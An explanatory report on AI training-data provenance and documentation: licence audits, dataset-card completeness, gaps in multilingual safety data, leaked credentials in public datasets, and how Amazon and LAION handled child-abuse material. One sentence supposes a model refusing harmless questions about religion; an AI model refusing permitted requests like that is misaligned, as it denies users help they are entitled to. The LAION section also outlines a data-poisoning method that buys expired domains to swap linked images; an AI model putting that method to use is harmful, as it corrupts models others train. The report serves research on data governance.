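*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the origins of 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used collections. The two largest collections had more than 400 datasets each. Several other collections were *preference datasets*, which record which of two answers to a request is better. Developers use them to make models more helpful or less harmful. They included Anthropic's HH (161,000 dialogues), OpenAI's comparisons of summaries (93,000 examples) and SHP (349,000 examples from Reddit).

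The team focused on licences, which state how a dataset's creators allow others to use it. For each dataset, annotators first gathered every licence they could find in the paper, in the collection, and on three websites: Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub, and Papers with Code, an index of research papers and their data. They then looked for a licence that the creators had clearly attached to the data. A label on Hugging Face counted only if the dataset's creator had added it, and a licence for the accompanying code did not count.

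Next, the annotators recorded the type of licence and whether it allowed commercial use, required credit, or required anyone who adapted the data to release the result on the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest condition. Finally, they recorded where the text came from, who had made the dataset and how widely others used it, because practitioners had said they consider these things as well as the licence.

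GitHub listed no licence for 72% of the datasets, Papers with Code for 70% and Hugging Face for 69%. After annotators traced the licences, the share without one fell to 31%. They also found that the listed terms were too permissive for 29% of the datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. Contributors had often mistaken the licence covering a project's code for one covering its data.

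These error rates include omissions, because the team treated a blank as more permissive than a restriction. Readers can separate omissions from incorrect entries using the team's counts for Hugging Face.

| What the annotators found | Labelled for commercial use | No licence listed | Labelled non-commercial or academic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 176 | 677 | 3 | 856 |
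| No licence from the makers | 164 | 395 | 11 | 570 |
| Non-commercial or academic use only | 122 | 217 | 93 | 432 |
| Total | 462 | 1,289 | 107 | 1,858 |

A company searching Hugging Face for datasets it could use commercially would have found 462 of these. The annotators confirmed the commercial-use label for only 176. The makers of another 122 allowed only non-commercial or academic use, and the annotators found no licence from the makers of the remaining 164.

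Most of the datasets with no licence listed on Hugging Face were less risky to use than they seemed. The annotators found licences for 894 of these 1,289 datasets, and 677 of those licences allowed commercial use. A cautious company that avoided all 1,289 would have rejected hundreds whose makers allowed commercial use.

Some of the restrictions are open to dispute. The team classed OpenAI's terms of use as non-commercial because they forbid customers from using the output to develop competing models. These terms made up 12.3% of the licences, but they are a contract between OpenAI and its customers, so they may not bind a developer who gets the data from someone else. A maker's licence also covers only what the maker owns. SQuAD's makers could set terms for the questions they had paid for, but Wikipedia's terms still apply to the paragraphs.

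Combining datasets can also create conflicts between licences. About 30% of the licences require anyone who adapts the data to keep the same terms, so a compiler who merges two datasets under different licences of this kind cannot comply with both. Mahari and colleagues found that compilers frequently replaced the original terms with their own, which were sometimes looser.

Dataset makers describe their sources in the prose of their papers, in no standard place, so volunteers went through about 500 papers to trace where the text came from. They still had to record the source of 7.0% of the datasets as undisclosed websites.

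To save others this work, the team released the Data Provenance Explorer, a tool that lets developers select datasets by licence or source and produces a "data provenance card" for the selection. The card is like a bibliography, with an entry for each dataset and links to the original documentation. Someone who merges two collections can join their cards, which would be awkward with two prose datasheets. However, the card only describes whole datasets. If someone shuffles the examples together without labelling each one with its source, a developer who later needs to remove a dataset can tell from the card that it was included, but not which examples to delete.

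A lost licence matters more for newer datasets, because more of them have licences and those licences are stricter. Between 50% and 80% of the datasets from before 2022 had no licence, compared with 12% of those from 2023. In 2023, 61% of datasets allowed only non-commercial or academic use, up from an average of 20% in earlier years.

In *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models*, Zewe quoted an outside view from Stella Biderman, head of EleutherAI, which develops open models. Biderman said that many policy proposals assume people can correctly identify the licences on data, and that the audit disproves this.

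Tracing a dataset back to its makers doesn't identify the models trained on it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, of which only 7.1% had any training dataset listed in their metadata. If the maintainers of a preference dataset discovered that some of its labels were wrong, they could look up affected models only in that small group and would have to guess at the rest. More models, 29.6%, have a tag naming the model they were built from. Someone who knows that one model was trained on the faulty labels can therefore find at least some of the models built from it.

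### How complete the cards are

A dataset card on Hugging Face is a text file at the top of the dataset's page. The site's template has five sections: a description of the dataset, its structure, its creation, considerations for using it, and additional information such as the licence. The creation section has most of what an auditor needs, including the data's source, the annotation method and any personal information. The considerations section is for biases and other limitations.

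Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face on 16 March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a dataset card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty. The researchers used a program to search the other 7,433 cards for the exact titles of five sections and check for text beneath each one. They counted a card as complete if all five sections had some text. By this measure, 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets were complete, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads. The gap would be wider if the second figure included datasets with no card.

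Users are better off than these figures might suggest, because most download the same few datasets. Just 82 datasets accounted for 80% of all downloads, and datasets with some text on their cards accounted for 95%. The study cannot establish whether good cards attract users or popular datasets are more likely to get good cards.

"Complete" overstates how thorough many of these cards are, since a card needs only one sentence under each heading to qualify. Even among the 100 most downloaded datasets, only 2.1% of the text was about considerations for use. The description made up 36.2% and the section on structure 33.6%. These two sections help a developer load the files and understand the columns.

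To find out what the cards contain, somebody has to read them. Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, used data from July 2022, when the site had 6,758 datasets and 71.5% of them had no card or an empty one. Two of the researchers took a random sample of 321 of the remaining cards and compared each with the template's 19 subsections, reaching an agreement score of 91%. They found the following information:

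| Information | Share of the 321 cards |
|---|---|
| Tasks the dataset supports | 43% |
| Licence | 41% |
| Who curated the dataset | 21% |
| Who produced the source data | 18% |
| Who annotated it | 12% |

If the sample is representative, only about 5% of all datasets on the site had a card naming the producers of the source data. The figure for annotators is especially low for a site that hosts preference data, in which the labels are people's opinions about which answer is better. If a model trained on such data refuses harmless questions about religion, for example, its developer will want to know who gave those opinions and what instructions they had.

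Lang Oreamuno and colleagues also compared the more downloaded half of their cards with the less downloaded half and found no significant difference. Yang and colleagues did find a gap, which may be because the two studies compared different groups. A random sample of 321 cards from 1,925 would include only about 17 of the 100 most downloaded datasets, so both halves consisted mostly of obscure ones. Good cards are probably concentrated among the most downloaded datasets. Surveys of the most popular datasets, such as *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), are a sensible way to learn what most users see, but they will make a repository look better documented than it is.

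The site has grown enormously since these surveys, but newer evidence suggests that the gaps remain. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* checked 3,338 datasets, along with the models and apps further down the chain, and found that 34.7% of the datasets had no README, the file that serves as the card, and 96.5% had no separate licence file. Datasets without that file may still be licensed, because people on Hugging Face usually give the licence as a label on the card. The label only names the licence, though, and some common licences require anyone who passes the material on to include the full text and the copyright notice.

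In *The Operationalization Gap*, Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von Saß and colleagues (2026) audited a much larger set of 29,000 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face and Zenodo, a repository for research data. They looked for a person or organisation responsible for the dataset, a statement of its origin, and a way to trace that origin. They trained a classifier on hand-labelled descriptions, used it to process the rest, and had people review selected results. Some descriptions contained individual pieces of this information, but those with a complete chain were "exceptionally rare".

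On Hugging Face, datasets with links to models trained on them had better descriptions, though few of these were complete either. Completeness depended more on how much attention a dataset received on the platform than on whether developers used it for training. A dataset can therefore be used to train many models and still have a poor description if few people visit its page. This may well happen to datasets that most developers get as part of a collection.

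### What a complete card can miss

Most cards describe a dataset as a whole, which can mislead readers if its parts differ in quality. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (August 2026), Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru looked for such differences in 21 resources for training and testing models on harmful content. Each resource covers Hausa, Swahili or French, and many include other languages too. The researchers treated the portion in each language as a separate "slice", which gave them 25 slices, and recorded 31 facts about each. They checked these facts against the methods and tables in each resource's paper, then the repository, and finally the released files.

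UbuntuGuard is a safety dataset in ten African languages. Experts wrote questions in English, and language models used these questions to generate safety policies and conversations. The dataset's makers then machine-translated everything and set a minimum score of 70 on an automatic measure of translation quality.

| Slice | Policies | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 93.30 | 96.99 |
| Hausa | **66.37** | 93.31 |

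The Hausa policies failed the makers' own test, but the makers released them anyway. Both languages had gone through the same process, including a check of 20 samples by one native speaker. The scores for the Hausa policies and conversations average 79.84, so even a separate figure for Hausa would have looked acceptable if it had combined the two.

The makers had published the low score in their paper, but a developer who read only that the dataset covers ten languages would not have known to look for it. If that developer trained a safety filter on the Hausa portion, the filter would learn from rules that had scored poorly on the makers' own measure of translation quality.

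Checking the files also showed that two datasets with working links lacked data described in their documentation. The paper on TukaBench, a set of harmful requests for testing models, describes 986 items in Hausa, but the release has 300 because the makers had not uploaded two components. The repository for NaijaOffens, a collection of offensive posts, lists 17,150 labelled tweets in a folder that does not exist.

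The audit also found the same Swahili tweets in four datasets, with different labels in each. One of the four, a political hate speech dataset of 101,014 items, merges three older collections. If someone asked one team to remove their tweet, the other datasets would still contain it. A developer who trained a model on one of the four and tested it on another might be testing it on posts from its training data.

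Filtering that suits a dataset's original purpose can do harm when the dataset is reused. The makers of one sentiment dataset deleted offensive posts while collecting it, which was reasonable for studying whether people were pleased or annoyed. Others later used it as safety data, for which the offensive posts would have been the most useful part.

Good documentation does not guarantee good labels either. XTREMESPEECH, a dataset of hateful and dangerous speech, has a full data statement, a document similar to a datasheet, and its makers recruited local fact-checkers as annotators. Yet they reported an agreement score of only 0.13 among the annotators of its Kenyan slice, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For 19 of the 25 slices in the audit, nobody had published a figure for agreement between people in that language, so users cannot tell whether those labels are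 better or worse than XTREMESPEECH's.

Onuoha and colleagues had one person grade each slice, and they corrected some early entries after reading the repositories more closely. This makes their judgments of each gap's seriousness less certain than their counts and scores, which others can check. They also studied only three languages, so they cannot say how common such gaps are in safety data generally.

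#### Working passwords in public datasets

Dataset makers can also be unaware of what is in their own files. Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked passwords and keys, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face for them. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, June 2026) reports that the search covered 187 million files and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. The company has a commercial interest in large numbers, but it tested whether each credential worked rather than just counting text that looks like a password.

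The number somewhat overstates the danger. Many of the 8,594 working database logins seem to belong to tutorials and hobby projects, and half of the databases of the most common type held less than 2.8 megabytes. But one login opened a database of 617.7 gigabytes, and 223 GitHub access tokens let anyone who had them change the owner's code, which other people might then install.

Hugging Face's dataset card template has a subsection on personal and sensitive information. Someone who collected a million code files could honestly write "none known" there without having looked for access keys. Only a search of the files would find them, and keys are unusually easy to search for because many have a recognisable format and a program can test whether they work. Sensitive information in the patients' letters from the earlier clinic example is harder to find because it has no such format and a program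 can't test it.

Someone pasted code into a chatbot, including a working key to the Amazon cloud account of a Brazilian lending company. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Other people copied the collection, bringing the number of mirrors to about 18. The company can cancel the key, which makes every copy useless at once, including any that a model has memorised. A patient's letter cannot be cancelled this way, and corrections rarely reach every copy so easily.

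### Whether documentation changes what engineers do

Even an accurate and complete datasheet is useful only if people read it and act on it. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested this with 23 people who worked with machine learning or were studying it. Each received a request from a fictional chain of jewellery shops for software to detect faces on its security cameras and later to recognise repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. They also received 171 photographs of faces as a sample of the training data. Boyd chose the photographs so that about 71% were of men and 89% were of people who appeared to be white.

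Boyd also gave 11 of the participants, chosen at random, a datasheet based on Gebru and colleagues' questions. According to the datasheet, the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and the people in them had not necessarily agreed to have them published. All the participants then had about 25 minutes to plan what they would do, thinking aloud as they worked, and Boyd interviewed them afterwards.

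Ten of the 11 participants who had the datasheet opened it, although three of them complained about its length and set it aside for a while. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical problem while they worked, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because a result at least this favourable to the datasheet would occur by chance about 15% of the time if the datasheet made no difference.

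The interviews suggest that datasheets affect when people think of a problem more than whether they can. All 12 participants without a datasheet raised at least one problem by the end, most only after Boyd's questions prompted them. The only person who never did was the participant who received a datasheet but did not open it. Boyd suggests that engineers may notice problems but not mention them because they do not think ethics is part of the task, and a datasheet may show engineers that it is.

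Four participants raised their first problem while reading the datasheet. Two began to worry about consent while reading about confidentiality, and the other two began to wonder about bias while reading about how the makers had selected the photographs. Only participants with a datasheet considered replacing the dataset (four did), perhaps because they knew enough about the data to reject it.

Some features of the experiment probably made the datasheet look more useful than it would be at work. The datasheet stated two of the problems outright, so participants could notice them partly by reading. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about race and policing. This would have made participants in both groups more alert to the problems in the request.

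Documentation can also reassure people too much. One participant took the datasheet's existence as a sign that "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired". This did little harm, because the participant still read the datasheet critically and asked why the makers had deleted some of the images, which the datasheet did not explain.

Later studies have not settled whether datasheets help the people who read them, because they examined other questions. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, for example, describes interviews with 14 people at one large technology company, who answered questions from a datasheet themselves. Their answers can show what makes datasheets hard to write.

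*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes a controlled experiment on DocML, a tool for writing model cards, the equivalent of data cards for models. Working with poor, incomplete cards, participants had to choose a model, then change one and update its card. The experiment compared people who had the tool with people who didn't. All of them knew about model cards, so it could not test whether having a card is better than having none. The researchers also recognised that a laboratory is a poor place to study whether the tool prompts people to write documentation, because taking part reminds everyone to do it.

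Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed formats for documenting AI data, models and systems. Only eight of the proposals included evidence from use in practice, and 14 further studies brought the sources of evidence to 22. They chose publications for relevance and did not try to find every one, so these counts do not cover the whole field.

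The review found other reasons why documentation may change nothing, besides the lack of time and incentives to write it. People who use a dataset may have little contact with those who made it. Those who notice an ethical problem may lack the authority to act, or may fear the consequences of speaking up. One of Boyd's participants made the same point: "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job." The experiment could not test this part of the problem because it ended when the participants had a plan, before anyone had to ask a manager to pay for better data.

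## Amazon's reports of abuse images without their sources

A developer can delete an item from its own copy of a dataset without knowing where the item came from. Amazon did this in 2025, when it scanned data gathered from the public web for training and removed more than a million images and videos that might have been child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports, but included almost nothing about where it had found them. NCMEC said it could do nothing with the reports.

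### The reports and the dispute about them

US law requires online companies to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know of it. It does not require them to look for it, as NCMEC vice president Staca Shehan told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Staca Shehan* (2026). Amazon searches its AI training data voluntarily, and in 2024 it opened a separate account for reporting what it found there. It sent 30,759 reports through that account in the first year, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. In 2025, Amazon compared "billions" of publicly available items with hashes of known abuse images. It removed and reported 1,098,047 items, about 36 times as many as the year before.

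The public at first misunderstood these reports. NCMEC's form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for anything from AI-generated pictures to real photographs found in training data. NCMEC received 485,000 reports with some link to AI in the first half of 2025, and *The New York Times* covered them under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. About 380,000 came from Amazon, which later said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

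In January 2026, Bloomberg journalists revealed a problem with Amazon's reports of CSAM from its AI training data, in an investigation that The Star republished as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026). Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tipline, told them the reports were "inactionable" because Amazon gave "very little to almost no information" about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. Other AI companies had also reported CSAM from their training data, but in far smaller numbers. *The Work Never Stops* (2026), by NCMEC, records just over 12,000 such reports from companies other than Amazon in 2025. McNulty said these companies' reports contained enough detail to pass on to the police. NCMEC criticised Amazon even though the company funds it and has a seat on its board.

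In a statement published in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* (2026), Amazon replied that it had told NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not be actionable "because of the third-party nature of the scanned data". It said it had kept the account for these reports separate so that they would not interfere with more useful reports from its other services. It also said it had deliberately set the scan to flag too much, which produced many false positives.

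NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only the week before, and that Amazon's reports had contained neither the files nor their hashes. "They choose not to give detail," it wrote. This is compatible with Amazon's warning, because Amazon could say in advance that its reports would lack detail without saying that most of them would be wrong.

Pfefferkorn blamed both organisations. Amazon could have explained in a few sentences, when the reports began, that they came from an over-inclusive scan of training data. NCMEC had known for at least a year that companies used its "Generative AI" box to mean different things, and its form had no specific field for the kind of hash used to match images. NCMEC replied that it was redesigning its system over several years, but that no form could make companies provide information they preferred to leave out.

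### Why nearly all the alarms were false

Amazon then had people review the flagged items. In April, Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that 4,376 were CSAM and the other 1,093,671 (99.60%) were false positives. It retracted the false reports.

This does not mean that the scan was wrong about most of what it examined. The share of flagged items that really are CSAM is

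*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of all scanned items that are CSAM, *d* is the share of those that the scan detects, and *f* is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. When *p* is tiny, even a very small *f* produces far more false alarms than real finds. Amazon has not said how many billions of items it scanned, so the table tries three totals.

| Items scanned (assumed) | Harmless items flagged by mistake | Items confirmed as CSAM |
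|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 457,000 |
| 5 billion | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 10 billion | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 2.3 million |

If the total was 2 billion, the scan correctly passed 99.945% of the harmless items and still produced over a million false alarms. For half of its alarms to be right, it could have flagged only about one harmless item in 457,000. These figures don't measure *d*. A scan for known images cannot detect new ones, and nobody has published an estimate of how many known ones it missed.

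The scan flagged so many harmless items because Amazon set it to accept loose matches. Exact hashes would almost never match a harmless picture by accident, so Amazon presumably used hashes that stay similar when someone crops or resizes an image. The user chooses how close two of these hashes must be to count as a match. A looser limit catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

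A loose limit makes sense for cleaning training data. Deleting 1.1 million harmless items from a collection of 2 billion removes only about 0.05% of it, which is worth accepting to remove even a few thousand abuse images. False reports are more harmful, because each one sends investigators after a crime that did not happen. Amazon used the same limit for both purposes. It could have deleted everything the scan flagged and reported only what a person had confirmed, which is roughly what it does now.

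At an assumed 30 seconds per item, checking all 1,098,047 items would have taken about 9,150 hours, or five years for one full-time employee. A reviewer would have seen confirmed abuse about once every two hours, or four times in a working day. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, companies may skip this step because they have too few reviewers or want to spare their staff from seeing the material.

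However, nobody else could do it. NCMEC had no files to look at. Even if Amazon had attached them, NCMEC could not have opened them without some indication that Amazon's staff had already viewed them, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file that the company has not viewed.

### Whether Amazon had the source addresses

In January, Amazon said "we don't have the data that comprises an actionable report". In April, it told Grassley that it had "identified URLs, where available," for the confirmed items and given them to NCMEC. Amazon did not say how many of the 4,376 items had a URL, or how it had found the URLs.

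The addresses may have been in Amazon's dataset all along, and its reporting system may have left them out. Or whoever prepared the dataset may have dropped them, and Amazon may have recovered some by going back to the raw crawl, asking a supplier or searching for the images again. Both explanations may be true for different parts of the data. The word "identified" fits either one, since identifying an address can mean looking it up in a table or finding it after a long search.

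Amazon's statements in January support the view that the information was missing. It said that the data came from outside sources and that it lacked details about their origin, but it did not explain how it had obtained the data. A remark that NCMEC attributed to an Amazon representative suggests instead that Amazon decided not to keep the information. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), the representative said Amazon had "intentionally designed" its systems "not to collect or retain information about the underlying content or the associated user". This account is second-hand and does not mention web addresses. If the remark does cover them, Amazon's system may have discarded addresses that were in the dataset before anyone wrote a report.

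Amazon's letter therefore leaves unclear whether the source information had been lost or only left out. It does show that Amazon could recover at least some addresses, because the company supplied them within three months of saying that it lacked the data for an actionable report.

The dataset's third-party origin can't be the reason that Amazon's reports lacked files and hashes. Amazon's scanner must have had each file to examine it and computed a hash to match it. Amazon's reviewers could still look at the items months later, so the company had either kept them or could get them again.

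The law allowed Amazon to leave these details out. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a report's contents are "at the sole discretion of the provider", and only information in the provider's custody or control is relevant. Congress added the words about discretion in *Public Law 115–395* (2018). NCMEC wants Congress to pass the STOP CSAM Act, which would require companies to report more.

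Amazon changed its practice without such a law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* summarises an August 2026 letter from NCMEC to Grassley. Amazon's staff now confirm what the scan finds on the public web before reporting it, and the reports include the source address, the file name and the file itself. Amazon also says that new filters have substantially reduced false positives, but it has not published the new rate. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* still lists Amazon AI Services among the companies whose 2025 reports lacked adequate information, but it notes "significant reporting improvements" in the early months of 2026.

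### Removing an item and acting on its source

Amazon's 2025 reports to NCMEC did not include where the images had been found. Amazon only needed to know which file to delete to remove an image from a training set, but NCMEC's work starts from the copy that is still on the web. Because Amazon was looking for images already identified as abuse, the location of another copy was the most useful information a report could add.

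NCMEC needs an image's web address to send the company hosting it a takedown notice. Shehan told the subcommittee that NCMEC sent more than 170,000 such notices to over 875 online platforms in 2025. Some platforms removed the material within an hour, but more than 45% of the platforms notified had not removed everything after 12 days, and some never replied.

NCMEC can also use the image itself to search for other copies. Shehan described a survivor of child sex trafficking who asked for help with four pictures that people were still posting years after her trafficker's prosecution. NCMEC found 288 more instances and notified five platforms, which removed them all. NCMEC can't begin such a search from a report with no file, hash or address.

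Police also need to know who posted an image, and Amazon has a better defense for not supplying this information. A social network can look up the account that uploaded a picture and the IP address its owner used. A company that collects public web pages sees only the page, so it cannot identify the uploader even with careful records. NCMEC counts a company as a poor reporter if at least half of its reports lack a location for the suspect or child. A company that scans crawled data could fail this test even if it sent the web address of every image. But investigators could still use the address to find out which site to ask, and the site may have the uploader's details.

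Addresses also become less useful as pages move or disappear, so delays in reporting them matter. Amazon didn't supply addresses for the images it found in 2025 until 2026, and by then some of the images may have moved to other sites. Any that stayed online remained available to people looking for them and to crawlers collecting training data.

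## LAION-5B: removing illegal links with hashes kept from an earlier check

LAION-5B is a list of web addresses and captions. LAION, the non-profit that published it, never distributed the images, whereas Amazon had images but could not, or did not, say where they came from. In December 2023 a Stanford researcher reported that some of the addresses led to child sexual abuse material. LAION later removed more than 2,000 links without opening any of them. It could do this because it had computed hashes of the images nine months before the report, for a different purpose.

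### A dataset made of links

Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher, founded LAION in 2021 to make open datasets and models. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) aimed to give outside researchers a collection as large as the private ones used to train models such as OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture's embedding lies close to that of a text describing it.

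The team searched Common Crawl's metadata for images with alt-text, the description a site's owner writes for people who cannot see the image, and downloaded them using about 300 small cloud computers. Programs discarded pairs with very small image files or very short captions, and CLIP scored how well each remaining image matched its caption. The team kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. This removed around 90% of 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs: 2.32 billion in English, 2.26 billion in other languages, and 1.27 billion in no clear language.

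Each record in the published dataset holds an identifier, the image's address, caption, width and height, and the CLIP score. Two more scores estimate how likely the image is to be sexual and to carry a watermark. Users get the pictures by running img2dataset, a program that visits each address and saves what it finds.

Links are much easier to share than images. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, while the records for the English part of the current version take up 467 gigabytes. LAION also did not own the copyright in the images, so distributing them would have carried more legal risk.

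The makers completed a full datasheet, in which they acknowledged the drawbacks of this design. According to the appendix to *LAION-5B*, they did not save the raw data, could not promise that the images would stay online, and would not offer an archive. They also said that they would not update the dataset, although they would remove items on request. People who regretted publishing a picture could delete it from their own site, and it would then be "automatically removed from LAION-5B". However, anyone who had already downloaded the picture would still have it.

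An auditor who opens LAION-5B sees links, captions and scores. To see an image, the auditor has to download whatever is at the link that day, which may not be what a model trained on. If the image is CSAM, downloading it is usually illegal. LAION had tried to filter out illegal images with CLIP and a list of keywords, but its lead engineer wrote in a public chat in 2021 that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) also quotes Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, who wrote before the Stanford report that people had spent much time looking for CSAM and found none. Those searches were weak evidence that there was none, because very few people could lawfully have looked.

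### Why LAION had hashes

LAION computed its hashes because of a different weakness in datasets made of links. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that whoever controls an address can change the picture there after the dataset's release. Anyone can buy a domain name once it expires. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. In a test on their own copy, the researchers replaced 1,000 of its roughly 400 million images, which made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

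They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack, but many images had changed for ordinary reasons. By April 2022, five months after LAION-400M's release, 175 million of its 408 million images differed measurably from the originals. The team also had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images from 2018. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, and either change gives the file a new hash.

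Carlini and colleagues told the dataset maintainers about the problem and advised them to publish a hash of each image. Anyone who downloads the images can then hash them and discard any that do not match. LAION-5B already had hashes, but LAION had computed them from each image's URL and caption, so they would stay the same if someone swapped the image. In March 2023 LAION computed hashes of the images themselves. At 32 bytes each, 5.85 billion hashes take up about 187 gigabytes.

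A user who had applied the hashes strictly to Conceptual Captions in 2023, as a defence against poisoning, would have discarded 1.8 million images that were still online, nearly all of them harmless. The hashes were useful for finding CSAM, however, because they preserved a trace of each file that stays the same when the page changes or disappears, which LAION-5B otherwise lacked.

### Thiel's audit

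In August 2022 somebody reported a LAION-5B entry to Hugging Face because its caption seemed to describe child abuse. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry anyway. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, later found another such caption and reported it to the Stanford Internet Observatory. David Thiel, the Observatory's chief technologist, began investigating in about September 2023. He published the results that December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) and explained the method in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023).

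Thiel could not check every image because his main tool, PhotoDNA, accepted only about five requests a second. PhotoDNA is a Microsoft service that compares pictures with known abuse images. At that rate, checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years, and checking just the 3% of images that LAION's classifier had marked as sexual would have taken 13 months. He therefore started with samples that seemed most likely to contain CSAM, judging by LAION's scores and by keywords.

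PhotoDNA uses *perceptual hashes*, as Amazon's scan presumably did. A simple perceptual hash shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than the average, as 64 ones and zeros. Resizing the picture changes few of them, so the resized copy still matches the original. PhotoDNA's hashes are more elaborate. The Stanford team sent PhotoDNA a picture's address, and the service fetched the picture and reported whether it matched, so the researchers never downloaded or saw the picture.

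The team passed each match to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may lawfully view such images. C3P confirmed or rejected the match and sorted the confirmed images by type. The team then used the dataset's embeddings to look for each confirmed image's *nearest neighbours*, the pictures with the most similar embeddings. C3P's check mattered here because a false match would have led the search to unrelated pictures. The search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for Thiel to run through PhotoDNA.

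To look for abuse images that nobody had yet identified, the team ran unmatched pictures through a classifier made by Thorn, a child safety organisation, in a temporary cloud environment. The team sent the addresses of the highest-scoring pictures to C3P.

Finally, the team compared the hashes in LAION's metadata with NCMEC's list of known CSAM. Thiel considered this method far from ideal because these were exact hashes, which match only if two files are identical. But unlike PhotoDNA, which has to fetch the picture, it uses stored hashes and can still find a match after the link has died.

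Outside bodies validated 1,008 of the 3,226 suspected items the audit found. The other 2,218 were unconfirmed, which does not mean anyone found them harmless. In his report, Thiel calls the findings "inherently a significant undercount", partly because about 30% of the links the team checked were already dead. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as other pictures, the true number would be about 1.4 times what the team found. Thiel expected abuse images to disappear faster, and told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was two to five times.

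The addresses, which Amazon's reports lacked, also let the team act on the sources. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the researchers sent the addresses to NCMEC and C3P, and that the pictures were being removed from the web.

### Matching 16.2 million hashes

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. LAION (2023) called this a temporary precaution. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of any CSAM data. LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, more than eight months later, on 30 August 2024.

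LAION asked other organisations for hashes of known abuse images and compared them with the hashes from March 2023, because it could not download the pictures again to inspect them. C3P supplied 14 million hashes, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that prosecutors allow to handle such material, supplied 2.2 million. Thiel supplied a much shorter list of his own. Each match identified a record to delete, so nobody at LAION had to visit the address.

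The lists could be compared only if they used the same kind of hash, because MD5 and SHA-256 produce unrelated fingerprints of the same picture. C3P's and the IWF's image lists used MD5. Carlini and colleagues had recommended SHA-256, which is harder to forge, but LAION had computed MD5 hashes as well. If LAION had kept only SHA-256 hashes, the partners would have had to hash their own collections again.

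The announcement of the new version, by LAION (2024), includes a dated log of the matching.

| Date in 2024 | Supplier | Hashes supplied | Links matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February | IWF | 1.5 million | 11 |
| 20 March | C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| 26 March | IWF, larger list | 2.2 million | 18, including the earlier 11 |
| 24 April | Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The suppliers' final counts (1,129, 18 and 1,714) add up to 2,861, but LAION reports a total of 2,236. The announcement does not explain the difference of 625. The likely reason is that some links matched more than one list and LAION counted each link once. Since the IWF had only 18 matches, nearly all the overlap must be between C3P and Thiel, at 607 to 625 links. An overlap of that size is plausible, because C3P had verified Thiel's finds. If none of the IWF's links were on the other lists, the total breaks down like this:

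| Lists on which the link matched | Links |
|---|---|
| Thiel only | 1,089 |
| C3P and Thiel | 625 |
| C3P only | 504 |
| IWF only | 18 |
| Total | 2,236 |

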